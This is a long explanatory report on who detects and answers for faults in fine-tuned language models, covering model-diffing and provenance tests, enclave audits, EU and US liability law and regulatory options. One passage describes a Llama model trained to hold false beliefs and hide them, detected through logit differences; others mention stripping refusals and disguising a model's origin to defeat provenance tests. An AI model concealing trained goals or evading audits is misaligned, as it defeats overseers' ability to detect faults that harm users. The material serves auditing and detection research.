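Comparing two models can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models using only their replies in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent both models 1,000 real chatbot prompts and had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies. They then grouped similar differences, summarised each group as a hypothesis ("model A does X more") and checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

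For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method correctly found that the adapted version gave harmful advice. The difference showed up in only 3.4% of the new prompts, but the method picked the right model every time. It failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman, because the assumption rarely appeared in the replies. Kempf and colleagues say the approach isn't ready to serve as a safety audit by itself. In the clinic firm's case, general chatbot prompts would contain very few questions about blood thinners, so the lab would have to supply its own prompts.

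Kocher and colleagues look at what the model nearly said as well as what it said. Their method needs each model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into next-token probabilities. For each token v after a passage x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = score from the adapted model − score from the original

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, note the 100 tokens that gained most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. One belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, and another concerned Kotlin code. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

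That is a good result for a first check that takes little effort, but the tokens show only the subject, not what the model now says about it. On the clinic firm's model, "ibuprofen" would probably rank high whether fine-tuning had improved the warnings or removed them.

If the firm used LoRA and shares both parts of the model, the lab could also prompt the model to report how it has changed. Yoshida and colleagues trained an extra module on fine-tuned models whose changes in safety they had already measured. When the module is attached to a new fine-tuned model, that model reports whether it has become safer or riskier in a given category. This worked to some extent on models and categories that weren't in the training data. They present it as a quick check before full testing, and their categories cover harmful requests but not missing warnings.

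### Who introduced the fault

A saved copy of the original model can also help assign blame. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses who can get car insurance and discriminates. If the original model discriminates too, they hold its maker responsible. If only the adapted version does, "the problem must be in the fine-tuning data set", and they hold the firm that adapted it responsible. They want a voluntary repository of original models to make such comparisons possible.

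This inference fails when a fault needs both the base and the fine-tuning. Suppose the lab tests its own model and a rival's, before and after training on the clinic firm's archive, and counts how often each omits the warning about ibuprofen. (These figures are invented.)

| Warning omitted | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's model | 1% | 12% |
| A rival's model | 1% | 1% |

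Reading across the top row, the archive caused the fault. Reading down the last column, the lab's model did. Both readings are correct, because changing either one would have prevented it. The part of the fault that belongs to the combination is

(12 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 11 percentage points

which here is the whole increase. With only the top row to go on, Hacker and Holweg's rule would put all of the blame on the firm.

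Real models differ in this way. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy test, the same training examples did more than twice as much damage to Llama-3.2-3B as to Qwen3-4B. Those examples were sound in their own setting, so it would be odd to say the problem "must be" in them.

Hacker and Holweg could reply that a company can be responsible for a problem it didn't cause. The firm chose the combination and was the only company that could test it before patients used it. That's a good reason to hold the firm responsible for the result, but it isn't the reason they give, and it is weaker if the lab knew that its model reacted badly to ordinary fine-tuning and didn't disclose it. They do accept that a lab can be liable for failing to warn about known limitations.

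A fairer test would add two training runs, one with the lab's model on a similar archive without the drug questions and one with a different model on the firm's archive. The testers should also run every version with and without the product's instructions, which can also cause faults. At the rates assumed earlier, each training run costs about $110, so nearly all the expense would be the clinicians' time.

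Even then, the comparison gives only rates, so it can't show whether the adaptation caused a particular omission. If the original model omits the warning 10% of the time and the adapted model 20%, about half of the adapted model's omissions would probably have happened anyway. For the patient in hospital with a bleed, the odds that the adaptation caused the omission are therefore about even.

### Testing a model without seeing it

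A firm may refuse to give its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may refuse to give the firm test questions that it could train on. Secure hardware can allow an audit without either disclosure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the two components. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a computer that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the operating system can't read it. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of what code the enclave has loaded and includes a number supplied by whoever is checking, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

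Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a testing system from these parts:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement.
3. The firm and the auditor check the statement, then send the weights and the tests in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score, tied to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
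5. If the product also runs in an enclave, each reply can carry proof that it came from the model with that score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They report an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a graphics processor, but their prices put it at nearly 50 times. The 21.7 figure matches the run without the enclave. They expect newer graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times.

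Price is less of a problem than speed and memory. The clinic firm would pay about $52 to test 3,000 replies of 300 tokens each. But at the prototype's 1.84 tokens a second, the test would take almost six days, even for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The firm's 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, slightly more than the prototype's machine could hold.

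The prototype also had to compress its model to 4 bits. The system can certify that the compressed model came from the original, and it treats test results for one as approximately valid for the other. Rager and colleagues found that storing Perplexity's model in 8 bits brought back refusals, which is a reason to doubt that approximation. A firm should have the enclave test the exact version that patients will use.

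A successful run proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, provided that the hardware is sound. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon, and researchers have broken some enclaves. A cryptographic proof avoids relying on the hardware. The firm's computer produces a mathematical proof that the stated model gave the stated output, and anyone can verify it without seeing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower. Neither technique improves a poor test, so an enclave could certify a perfect score on questions that never mention warfarin.

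### Finding out whose model it is

All of these checks assume that the lab knows which products use its model, but Cursor's launch post in March 2026 didn't say that its model was built on Kimi. Researchers have developed several tests of whether one model is derived from another, and they differ mainly in the access they need.

The simplest way to check whether a product was built on a lab's model is to compare their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to both and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test repeats the count between the product and unrelated models, because any two models agree some of the time. The product counts as a descendant of the lab's model only if it agrees significantly more often with that model than with any of the unrelated ones.

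*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks instead for distinctive mistakes. It searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the lab's model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. If a suspect model makes the same mistakes with the options in four different orders, it is probably related to the lab's model.

A lab can also use the order of its training data, which it usually shuffles at random. Models remember recent examples slightly better than early ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, therefore compute

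ρ = rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect gives to training example i and tᵢ is that example's place in the order. An unrelated model has no way of reflecting a random order, so the test gives an exact probability that a correlation this strong would arise by chance.

If the suspect model's weights are public, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares them directly with the upstream model's. Training starts from random numbers, so similar internal units in two independently trained models would be in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy keeps them where they were.

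| Test | What the lab needs from the suspect | Measured result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | Found 80–90% of descendants among more than 600 models; 90–95% of its positive verdicts were right | Largest model had 4 billion parameters |
| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Found 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms | Not tested against anyone trying to evade it |
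| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or enough answers to estimate them | Chance probability of about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six of over 40 descendants | Lab must have kept a record of a shuffled order |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Treats a model trained on another's outputs as independent |

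Stemma is also quick, taking about four and a half minutes to prepare the questions and 38 seconds to check a suspect model. In Stemma's own comparison, next-token agreement found only 19.4% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate, mainly because a chat product formats its prompts differently from a raw base model. When every model received raw prompts, the best older method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%. Stemma might still fail on the clinic firm's product, which may decline to answer quiz questions.

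Suppose a lab checks 1,000 products, 50 of which use its model. At Stemma's rates, it would correctly identify about 44 of them and wrongly accuse about 10 others. Zhang, Safronov and Martin call the result statistical evidence and say that nobody should act on it alone. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, because statistics of the two models' weights have an average correlation of 0.927. The correlation is strikingly high, but unlike the training-order test, this method doesn't give an exact probability of a chance match.

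Heavy retraining doesn't necessarily hide a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues recognised Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after it had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of the original amount. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a firm that did that much training would become the provider of a new model. Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with, because someone can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats the simple weight comparison. A second version of the test matches the units first and still works, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

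Kuditipudi and colleagues have two methods that work even from text alone, such as a social media account's posts. One needs several hundred thousand tokens, while the other needs only a few hundred but requires the lab to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data reshuffled. For the clinic firm's base model, each repeat of the last 1% would take about 55,000 chip-hours and cost about $166,000.

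### What the lab can do after a bad result

Suppose the lab confirms that its model tends to stop warning about ibuprofen once a firm fine-tunes it on clinic messages. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the usual remedies for a faulty model and its descendants are to withdraw them, retrain them or strengthen their defences. But they have in mind an organization that controls all the models. Once the firm has downloaded the weights, only the firm can apply these remedies to its version.

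The lab can publish a notice of the fault with the test questions that reveal it, so that every firm can check its own product. This suits an accidental fault like the missing warning. Publishing is riskier if a few examples can make the model help with weapons, because the notice would also help attackers find the fault.

The upstream provider can also release a corrected model, but this helps patients only if firms switch to it. The clinic firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. If it used LoRA, its old matrices might still fit the new weights, but nobody would have tested the combination.

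A firm that cooperates can act much faster than that, by filtering replies about blood thinners the same day and retraining later.

If a firm ignores the warning, the lab can refuse it future models, report it to the authorities or sue it for breaking the licence. It can also ask hosting companies to stop running the model and sharing sites to remove it. A licence gives the lab a legal claim but doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Nikolić and colleagues cite reports that Llama 3.1 was used for military operations, in breach of Meta's terms. None of these measures works if the model is on a private machine and the lab can't identify the owner, and the lab can't prevent that owner from fine-tuning it again.

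## Who pays when a fine-tuned model causes harm

Warning a firm about a fault or ending its licence does not help a patient who is already in hospital. Compensation depends on liability law, which is separate from the duties in the AI Act. The patient may receive nothing when a regulator fines a lab, but a court can make a firm pay even if it followed every rule. The patient who had the bleed in December 2026 might still have a claim, although quite possibly no company had broken the AI Act.

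In both the EU and the United States, the company that sold the product is the easiest to sue, whichever company caused the fault. Suing the lab is possible but harder. The two companies can then argue about how to split the damages, though their contract has often settled that in the lab's favour.

### What counts as defective in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. Lawyers call this strict or no-fault liability. The directive covers software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, where lawyers disputed whether software counted as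 a product.

The directive covers death, injury (including a bleed or medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so a customer whose AI agent loses their money can't claim under it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, given the product's foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Many of a clinic's patients take several medicines, so they can expect a product that answers questions about painkillers to take account of that. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The new rules set no percentage of missing warnings at which a product becomes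 defective, and no court has yet had to choose one under them.

The firm might object that its product only gave out information, which is not a product under the directive. Its lawyers would certainly cite *VI v KRONE*, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim of this kind in 2021. A reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The clinic firm's case looks different, since its software composes a new reply for each patient and the new directive recognises that software can cause damage by running. A court would probably side with the patient.

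### Which companies the patient can sue

The clinic firm is the manufacturer of the messaging product and is liable for the whole product, including any defective component. The lab is also liable if its model was a defective component and made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so the patient probably doesn't have to prove that a file of weights is a product.

If the lab is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or from the lab's authorised representative. The directive defines a representative broadly enough that it could include the one a foreign lab must appoint under the AI Act, so anyone who takes that job could face such claims.

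When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, which is called joint and several liability. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others, which is called recourse. The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient, but the patient's own carelessness can, for instance if they took ibuprofen after a pharmacist had told them never to.

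The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The universities behind Apertus would probably qualify, so a firm that built a product on their model would be liable for the model's defects and the universities would not. A company that publishes weights free of charge can't assume it qualifies, because giving something away can still be commercial activity. Meta's Llama licence also restricts how people may use the model, so it is doubtful that Llama counts as free and open-source software.

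A lab that is sued has three defences that matter here:

- **The defect arose later.** The lab can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. This suits a lab that published open weights. It fails if the defect comes from software or changes still under the lab's control, so a lab that hosts the model is in a weaker position.
- **The product's design caused it.** A component maker escapes liability if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the instructions its customer gave.
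- **Nobody could have discovered it.** The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. Finland's draft law leaves this defence out, while Germany and several others keep it, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

The clinic firm can also use the third defence, but it is becoming less likely to succeed. Bakman and colleagues showed that sound training examples can teach a model to give bad advice elsewhere, so a firm can now hardly argue that no one could have discovered the danger.

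### Proving it without seeing the model

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but knows almost nothing about how the product works. The directive therefore lets a patient with a plausible claim ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

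A court must presume that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The AI Act's high-risk rules could count as mandatory safety rules, but not for a medical product until August 2028. Rules on medical devices may count before then.

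Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Serious bleeding is what one would expect when someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity and say that the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut all these presumptions, most obviously with good test records.

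These rules help the patient much more than they help the firm. They don't apply when the firm has paid the patient and wants the lab to contribute, because the directive leaves recourse to national law. The firm may then have to prove that the fault was in the base model, using whatever technical access its contract allows.

### How many countries are ready

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the law was published on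 27 October. On 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft.

A patient generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, the patient has to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. In August, France was still holding consultations and had a working group on its new law. If France is late, the patient in Lyon could have a weaker claim than one in Hamburg who received the same reply from the same model.

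The directive also leaves some choices to each country, such as whether to compensate pain and suffering. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing the burden of proof, and doubts whether the directive permits that.

Harms outside the directive fall under national tort law, where the injured person usually has to prove that someone was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with the MEP Brando Benifei, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of suppliers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back.

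Hacker and Holweg expect national courts to hold both labs and firms to a duty of care anyway. They cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google search suggestions that linked people's names with defamatory words. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it knew of the problem. By the same reasoning, a clinic firm that ignores one complaint about ibuprofen faces a much greater legal risk after the second.

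### Whether a new provider is a new manufacturer

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want this rule to match the AI Act exactly, so that a firm that becomes a new provider by modifying a model also becomes a new manufacturer.

They argue that the AI Act's definition should determine which modifications are substantial. The directive relies first on product-safety law for this, and although the EU's general law on consumer products has a definition, the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI. Using the AI Act's definition would also spare companies from applying two definitions to one change.

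Suppose the clinic firm hires a contractor, which downloads the lab's model, trains it on 1,000 examples and returns a version that no longer warns about bleeding. Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, the contractor would be both a provider and a manufacturer, because it should have noticed a major risk. But the Commission adopted only the one-third compute rule, and the contractor used millions of times less compute than that threshold. If the two roles always go together, the contractor isn't a manufacturer by this route, and the patient may have to prove that the contractor was careless.

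The directive's wording supports a better result. The AI Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, while the one-third rule is about models and comes from guidelines that don't bind courts. If safety law sets no threshold for models, the directive's own test applies. Under that test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The amount of compute used doesn't matter. Removing a warning about bleeding clearly increases the risk, so the parties would argue about what the lab foresaw.

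Hacker and Holweg's equation therefore seems to hold in only one direction. A firm that exceeds the one-third threshold will very probably be a manufacturer, but a firm far below it may be one too. They would presumably welcome that outcome, since risk is also part of their own test, but they would have to give up the exact match for as long as the Commission relies on compute.

The clinic firm is a manufacturer even if it never fine-tuned anything, because it developed the messaging product and sells it under its own name. Either fact is enough, so the debate matters less for the firm than it seems to.

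A modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This rule works for a refurbished car with new brakes and an old engine. But fine-tuning, even with LoRA, can change how the whole model behaves, so a firm would find it hard to show that any part was unaffected.

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" also matters, because under the directive a manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorises or consents to. A lab that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers surely authorises the change. If the directive is read literally, an open licence that lets anyone modify the model might also count as consent, which would expose the lab to liability for defects that strangers introduce. A court may well reject that reading. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to other companies' components merely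 by making it technically possible to integrate them, though expressly permitting modification goes well beyond that.

### Suing a model supplier in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from state courts. A patient can sue for negligence by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care, or for product liability by showing a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, under which a product's design may be defective if the manufacturer fails to guard against foreseeable misuse.

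Suppliers of components have their own rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

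Otherwise the company that assembled the product is responsible. The reasoning is that someone who sells a sound valve can't be expected to check every machine that contains one. The Restatement's commentary adds that a basic raw material such as sand or gravel can't have a defective design.

An unaligned base model looks a little like sand, since the buyer knows that it needs more work and decides what to make of it. But the comparison favours the lab too much, because the lab chose the data from which the model learned everything it does, and the buyer usually can't inspect that data. An aligned model sold as ready for medical questions is more like the valve, and can be defective by itself.

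Hosted fine-tuning raises the question of what counts as substantial participation. Under the Restatement's commentary, neither building a component to a customer's specification nor providing technical help is enough by itself. A host that only runs the customer's file through a standard service is probably safe, but it takes a larger risk if its engineers help choose the training data and design the product's replies.

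The most relevant ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with chatbots on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed product-liability claims over the app's design. She also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google had done so. The ruling shows only that such a claim can survive a first attempt to dismiss it, but that is enough to give a model supplier a reason to settle.

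Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the lab and the firm that fine-tunes its model, though they can still dispute whether they caused the harm and whose fault it was. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, proposed treating AI systems as products under federal law and making a company that deploys a system liable as a developer if it substantially modifies that system.

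If either the lab or the firm is bankrupt, an American patient may also collect less from the other than a European patient would. Many states limit some or all of what a defendant pays to its own share of the fault, so the patient may lose the bankrupt company's share.

### What the contracts promise

Neither the lab nor the firm can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient under the EU directive. But they can largely decide between themselves who bears the cost, and the standard terms are one-sided. The table compares the 2025 terms of two hosted services with two open-weight licences: Meta's Llama 3.3 licence and Apache 2.0, which covers Apertus.

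| Terms | What the supplier promises | Who covers a patient's claim | If the firm breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's business terms | The service matches its documentation | The firm, for claims about its own application | OpenAI can suspend or end access |
| Microsoft's product terms | The service meets agreed levels, such as uptime | The firm, where a failure could cause death or serious injury | Microsoft can suspend or end access |
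| Llama 3.3 licence | Nothing: the model comes "as is" | The firm, for any claim about its use of the model | Meta can end the licence, and the firm must delete the model |
| Apache 2.0 | Nothing: the model comes "as is" | Not allocated, except that the firm covers the makers for any warranty it adds itself | The maker can sue for infringement |

None of these suppliers promises that the model will give safe answers. Microsoft's clause on dangerous uses shifts the most liability to the firm, which must cover Microsoft even against claims that Microsoft was negligent. OpenAI's usage policy forbids tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, so a firm whose product answers patients on its own may already be in breach when a patient is hurt.

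Both hosts do protect customers against copyright lawsuits, though that protection would not help with a bleed. OpenAI excludes claims that arise from a customer's fine-tuning, while Microsoft still defends a customer who has customised a model, provided the customer had the right to use the training data and kept the required safeguards on.

The hosts also cap what they owe the firm, generally at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. Those fees depend on how much the firm uses the service, so the cap is unrelated to how badly a patient might be hurt.

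None of the four sets of terms gives the firm a right to audit how the lab trained and tested its model. EU data-protection law lets a firm check how a host handles patients' messages, but this right doesn't extend to the model's safety.

A negotiated contract can do better. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that labs require customers to report their fine-tuning, accept audits, supply documents and pay any fine the lab incurs because of their breach. Orrick is concerned that when a fine-tune falls below the one-third line, the AI Act seems to leave the lab responsible for documenting a version it didn't make, and doesn't oblige the customer to tell the lab anything. These clauses all protect the lab, so a well-advised clinic firm would also ask for the lab's safety-test results, prompt notice of known faults, and a higher cap on the lab's liability for injuries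 that the base model causes.

Labs that publish open weights cannot add such clauses as freely if they want to keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, although the Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

The directive's one rule on recourse between companies lets a small software maker agree with a customer that the customer won't seek reimbursement from it after paying a victim. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that Germany's government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already permits such agreements. If so, large labs may also be able to use them in Germany, though German courts strike down unfair standard terms between businesses.

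### The patient's bleed, with two different causes

Suppose the clinic firm's product goes on sale in Germany in January 2027, a patient on warfarin is hospitalized after it approves ibuprofen, and the damages come to €100,000. The firm paid its host, which also made the model, €30,000 in the previous year. (All the figures here are invented.)

**The fault is in the base model.** The lab's original model leaves out the warning 12% of the time, and fine-tuning doesn't change that. The patient sues the firm and obtains its test records, but doesn't have to show which company introduced the fault. The court finds the product defective, presumes that the defect caused the bleed, and orders the firm to pay €100,000.

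The firm then seeks compensation from the lab, which replies that it sold a general model and that the firm chose to use it to advise patients. This argument is good if the lab advised against medical use in its documents, but poor if its sales team promoted that use. If the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the lab, the firm should recover €70,000. But if the cap in the contract holds, the firm gets €30,000 and bears the remaining €70,000 of the loss. Under a clause like Microsoft's, it might recover nothing.

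If the patient had sued the lab instead, the lab would have owed the patient the full €100,000 and could then have tried to recover it from the firm under the same contract. The lab would bear the cost only if the firm couldn't pay or a court struck down the clause.

The lab's legal position is strongest if it supplied a base model without safety training and described it honestly. Nobody is entitled to expect reliable warnings from a model labelled that way, and the firm chose to release it without aligning it. An American court would probably reach a similar result under the component rule. A lab that does less alignment, and openly says so, is therefore likely to pay less for this kind of injury.

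**The fault comes from the firm's data.** This time the original model omits the warning 1% of the time, and training on the archive raises that to 12%. The patient's case against the firm is unchanged. It doesn't help the firm that every reply in the archive was correct, because no-fault liability depends on the product, not on how carefully the firm chose its data.

The lab will argue that its model was sound when the firm received it. If the lab ran the training on its own servers, it may count as having controlled the change, but it can answer that it followed the firm's instructions by training on the uploaded file. The firm will probably bear the whole €100,000. Its best hope is to show that the lab knew its model reacted badly to ordinary fine-tuning and did not disclose this. That failure could count as a defect in the model, or as negligence under American law, but the firm would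 have to get the evidence for it from the lab.

If the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, the patient is much worse off than if the fault had been in the base model. The lab probably isn't liable, and the clinic is liable only if its staff were careless. The directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for victims in this situation but doesn't require them to.

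## Whether to place the duty upstream, downstream or on both

Liability law mostly decides which company pays for an injury. To prevent injuries, lawmakers could put more duties on the lab, the firm or both. They would find it harder to predict which company would then do the safety work, because each can adjust to what the law requires of the other.

### Three options for lawmakers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compares the options for the EU and the UK. Its definition of a downstream developer covers anyone who modifies another developer's model, including people who only build tools around it. This group is very large. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning,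 grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

One option is to directly regulate the firms that adapt models. An authority could then act against the company that made a dangerous change, and a careful firm would know its legal obligations. Even with a light duty, such as registering, the authority would learn who is modifying which models. But the costs would fall hardest on small companies. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check. A firm might also be unable to comply, since it can weaken a safeguard without noticing and may lack the access to repair it.

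Companies that sell medical software are used to regulation, so the clinic firm is a poor example of the first problem. It illustrates the second well, because the firm could train the model on only correct replies and the model could still stop giving the warning about ibuprofen.

Lawmakers could instead make the lab limit the risks of modification. The lab might screen its customers, refuse to fine-tune on certain kinds of data, or monitor what customers do with the result. Its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, could also leave a margin for abilities that customers add later. That margin may have to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than training with five times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training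 cost.

A duty on labs would cover fewer companies than a duty on the firms that adapt their models, and labs have more money and expertise. Many labs already take some of the steps it would require. But no lab can foresee every modification, and one that has to answer for its customers' changes may forbid changes or start storing everyone's conversations. A lab barred from training on some type of data could set up a subsidiary to do it. An authority with powers only over the lab couldn't stop a customer who made a model dangerous. Most of the required steps are also impractical once the model's weights are public.

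The lightest option is to pass no new regulation and rely on tort law, backed by voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and a company whose product hurts nobody pays nothing. Governments can issue guidance quickly and use it to test a requirement before making it compulsory. But injured people struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, courts develop the law slowly, and thousands of small firms may never read the guidance. The EU's new liability rules make the proof easier, but people still receive compensation only after they have been harmed.

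Williams and colleagues recommend a sequence that combines all three. Governments should issue guidance now, and any law on upstream risk should cover foreseeable modifications. Authorities should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate downstream firms only if it continues. Under their tentative design, a firm would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and at least one of these was true:

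- The firm intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
- The firm had some other reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk. The lab might have warned against that kind of change, for example, or the firm might have used a lot of compute.

Such a firm would have to register and then show either that its change hadn't raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the danger.

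A test based on knowledge would fix a weakness in the Commission's one-third rule. Someone who uses a few hundred examples to strip the refusals from a very capable open model has knowingly altered its safeguards, so the amount of compute wouldn't matter. The clinic firm would probably have no duties, because it didn't knowingly alter any safeguards. That could change if the lab warned its customers that fine-tuning on clinic messages can remove drug warnings, because the firm would then have a reason to suspect a problem. The drawback is that a firm can avoid the duties by never comparing its model with the original, since it is then less likely to learn that it has damaged anything.

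The proposal rests on little evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, possibly because injuries are hard to trace to a modification. The lack of evidence favours starting with guidance and monitoring, but waiting for proof of harm could take a long time.

### Responsibility that follows control

Williams and colleagues describe responsibility as distributed, because the lab and the firm control different aspects of the model. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, proposes that each company have duties over the decisions it controls. The lab would answer for training, testing and the decision to release. A site that distributes the weights would answer for accurate information about their origin and for checking the files. The company that builds the product would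 answer for what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users would answer for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert draws a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented the accident. He would let a government block a model's release only if releasing it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

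The rule works well when one party makes each decision. If the clinic firm lets its software send replies about drugs without a clinician's approval, that was the firm's choice, whoever trained the model. The rule works less well for fine-tuning, because the firm's archive and the lab's model can together cause a reply to omit a warning.

A firm with open weights also has control without full knowledge, since it can change every parameter in the model but can't see the pretraining data. Duties based purely on control would hold the firm responsible for faults that only the lab could have noticed.

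Companies may also give up control to avoid duties. A lab that hosts its model can monitor every request, and under a crude version of the rule it would have more duties than a lab that publishes the weights and has no further involvement. Buytaert avoids this by treating the release as a decision for which the lab remains responsible. It follows that a lab planning to publish its weights should test more beforehand than one that can still correct its model later. Buytaert, a self-described supporter of open weights, doesn't go that far, but he thinks the strongest argument for restricting a release is that nobody can recall it.

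### China's registered models

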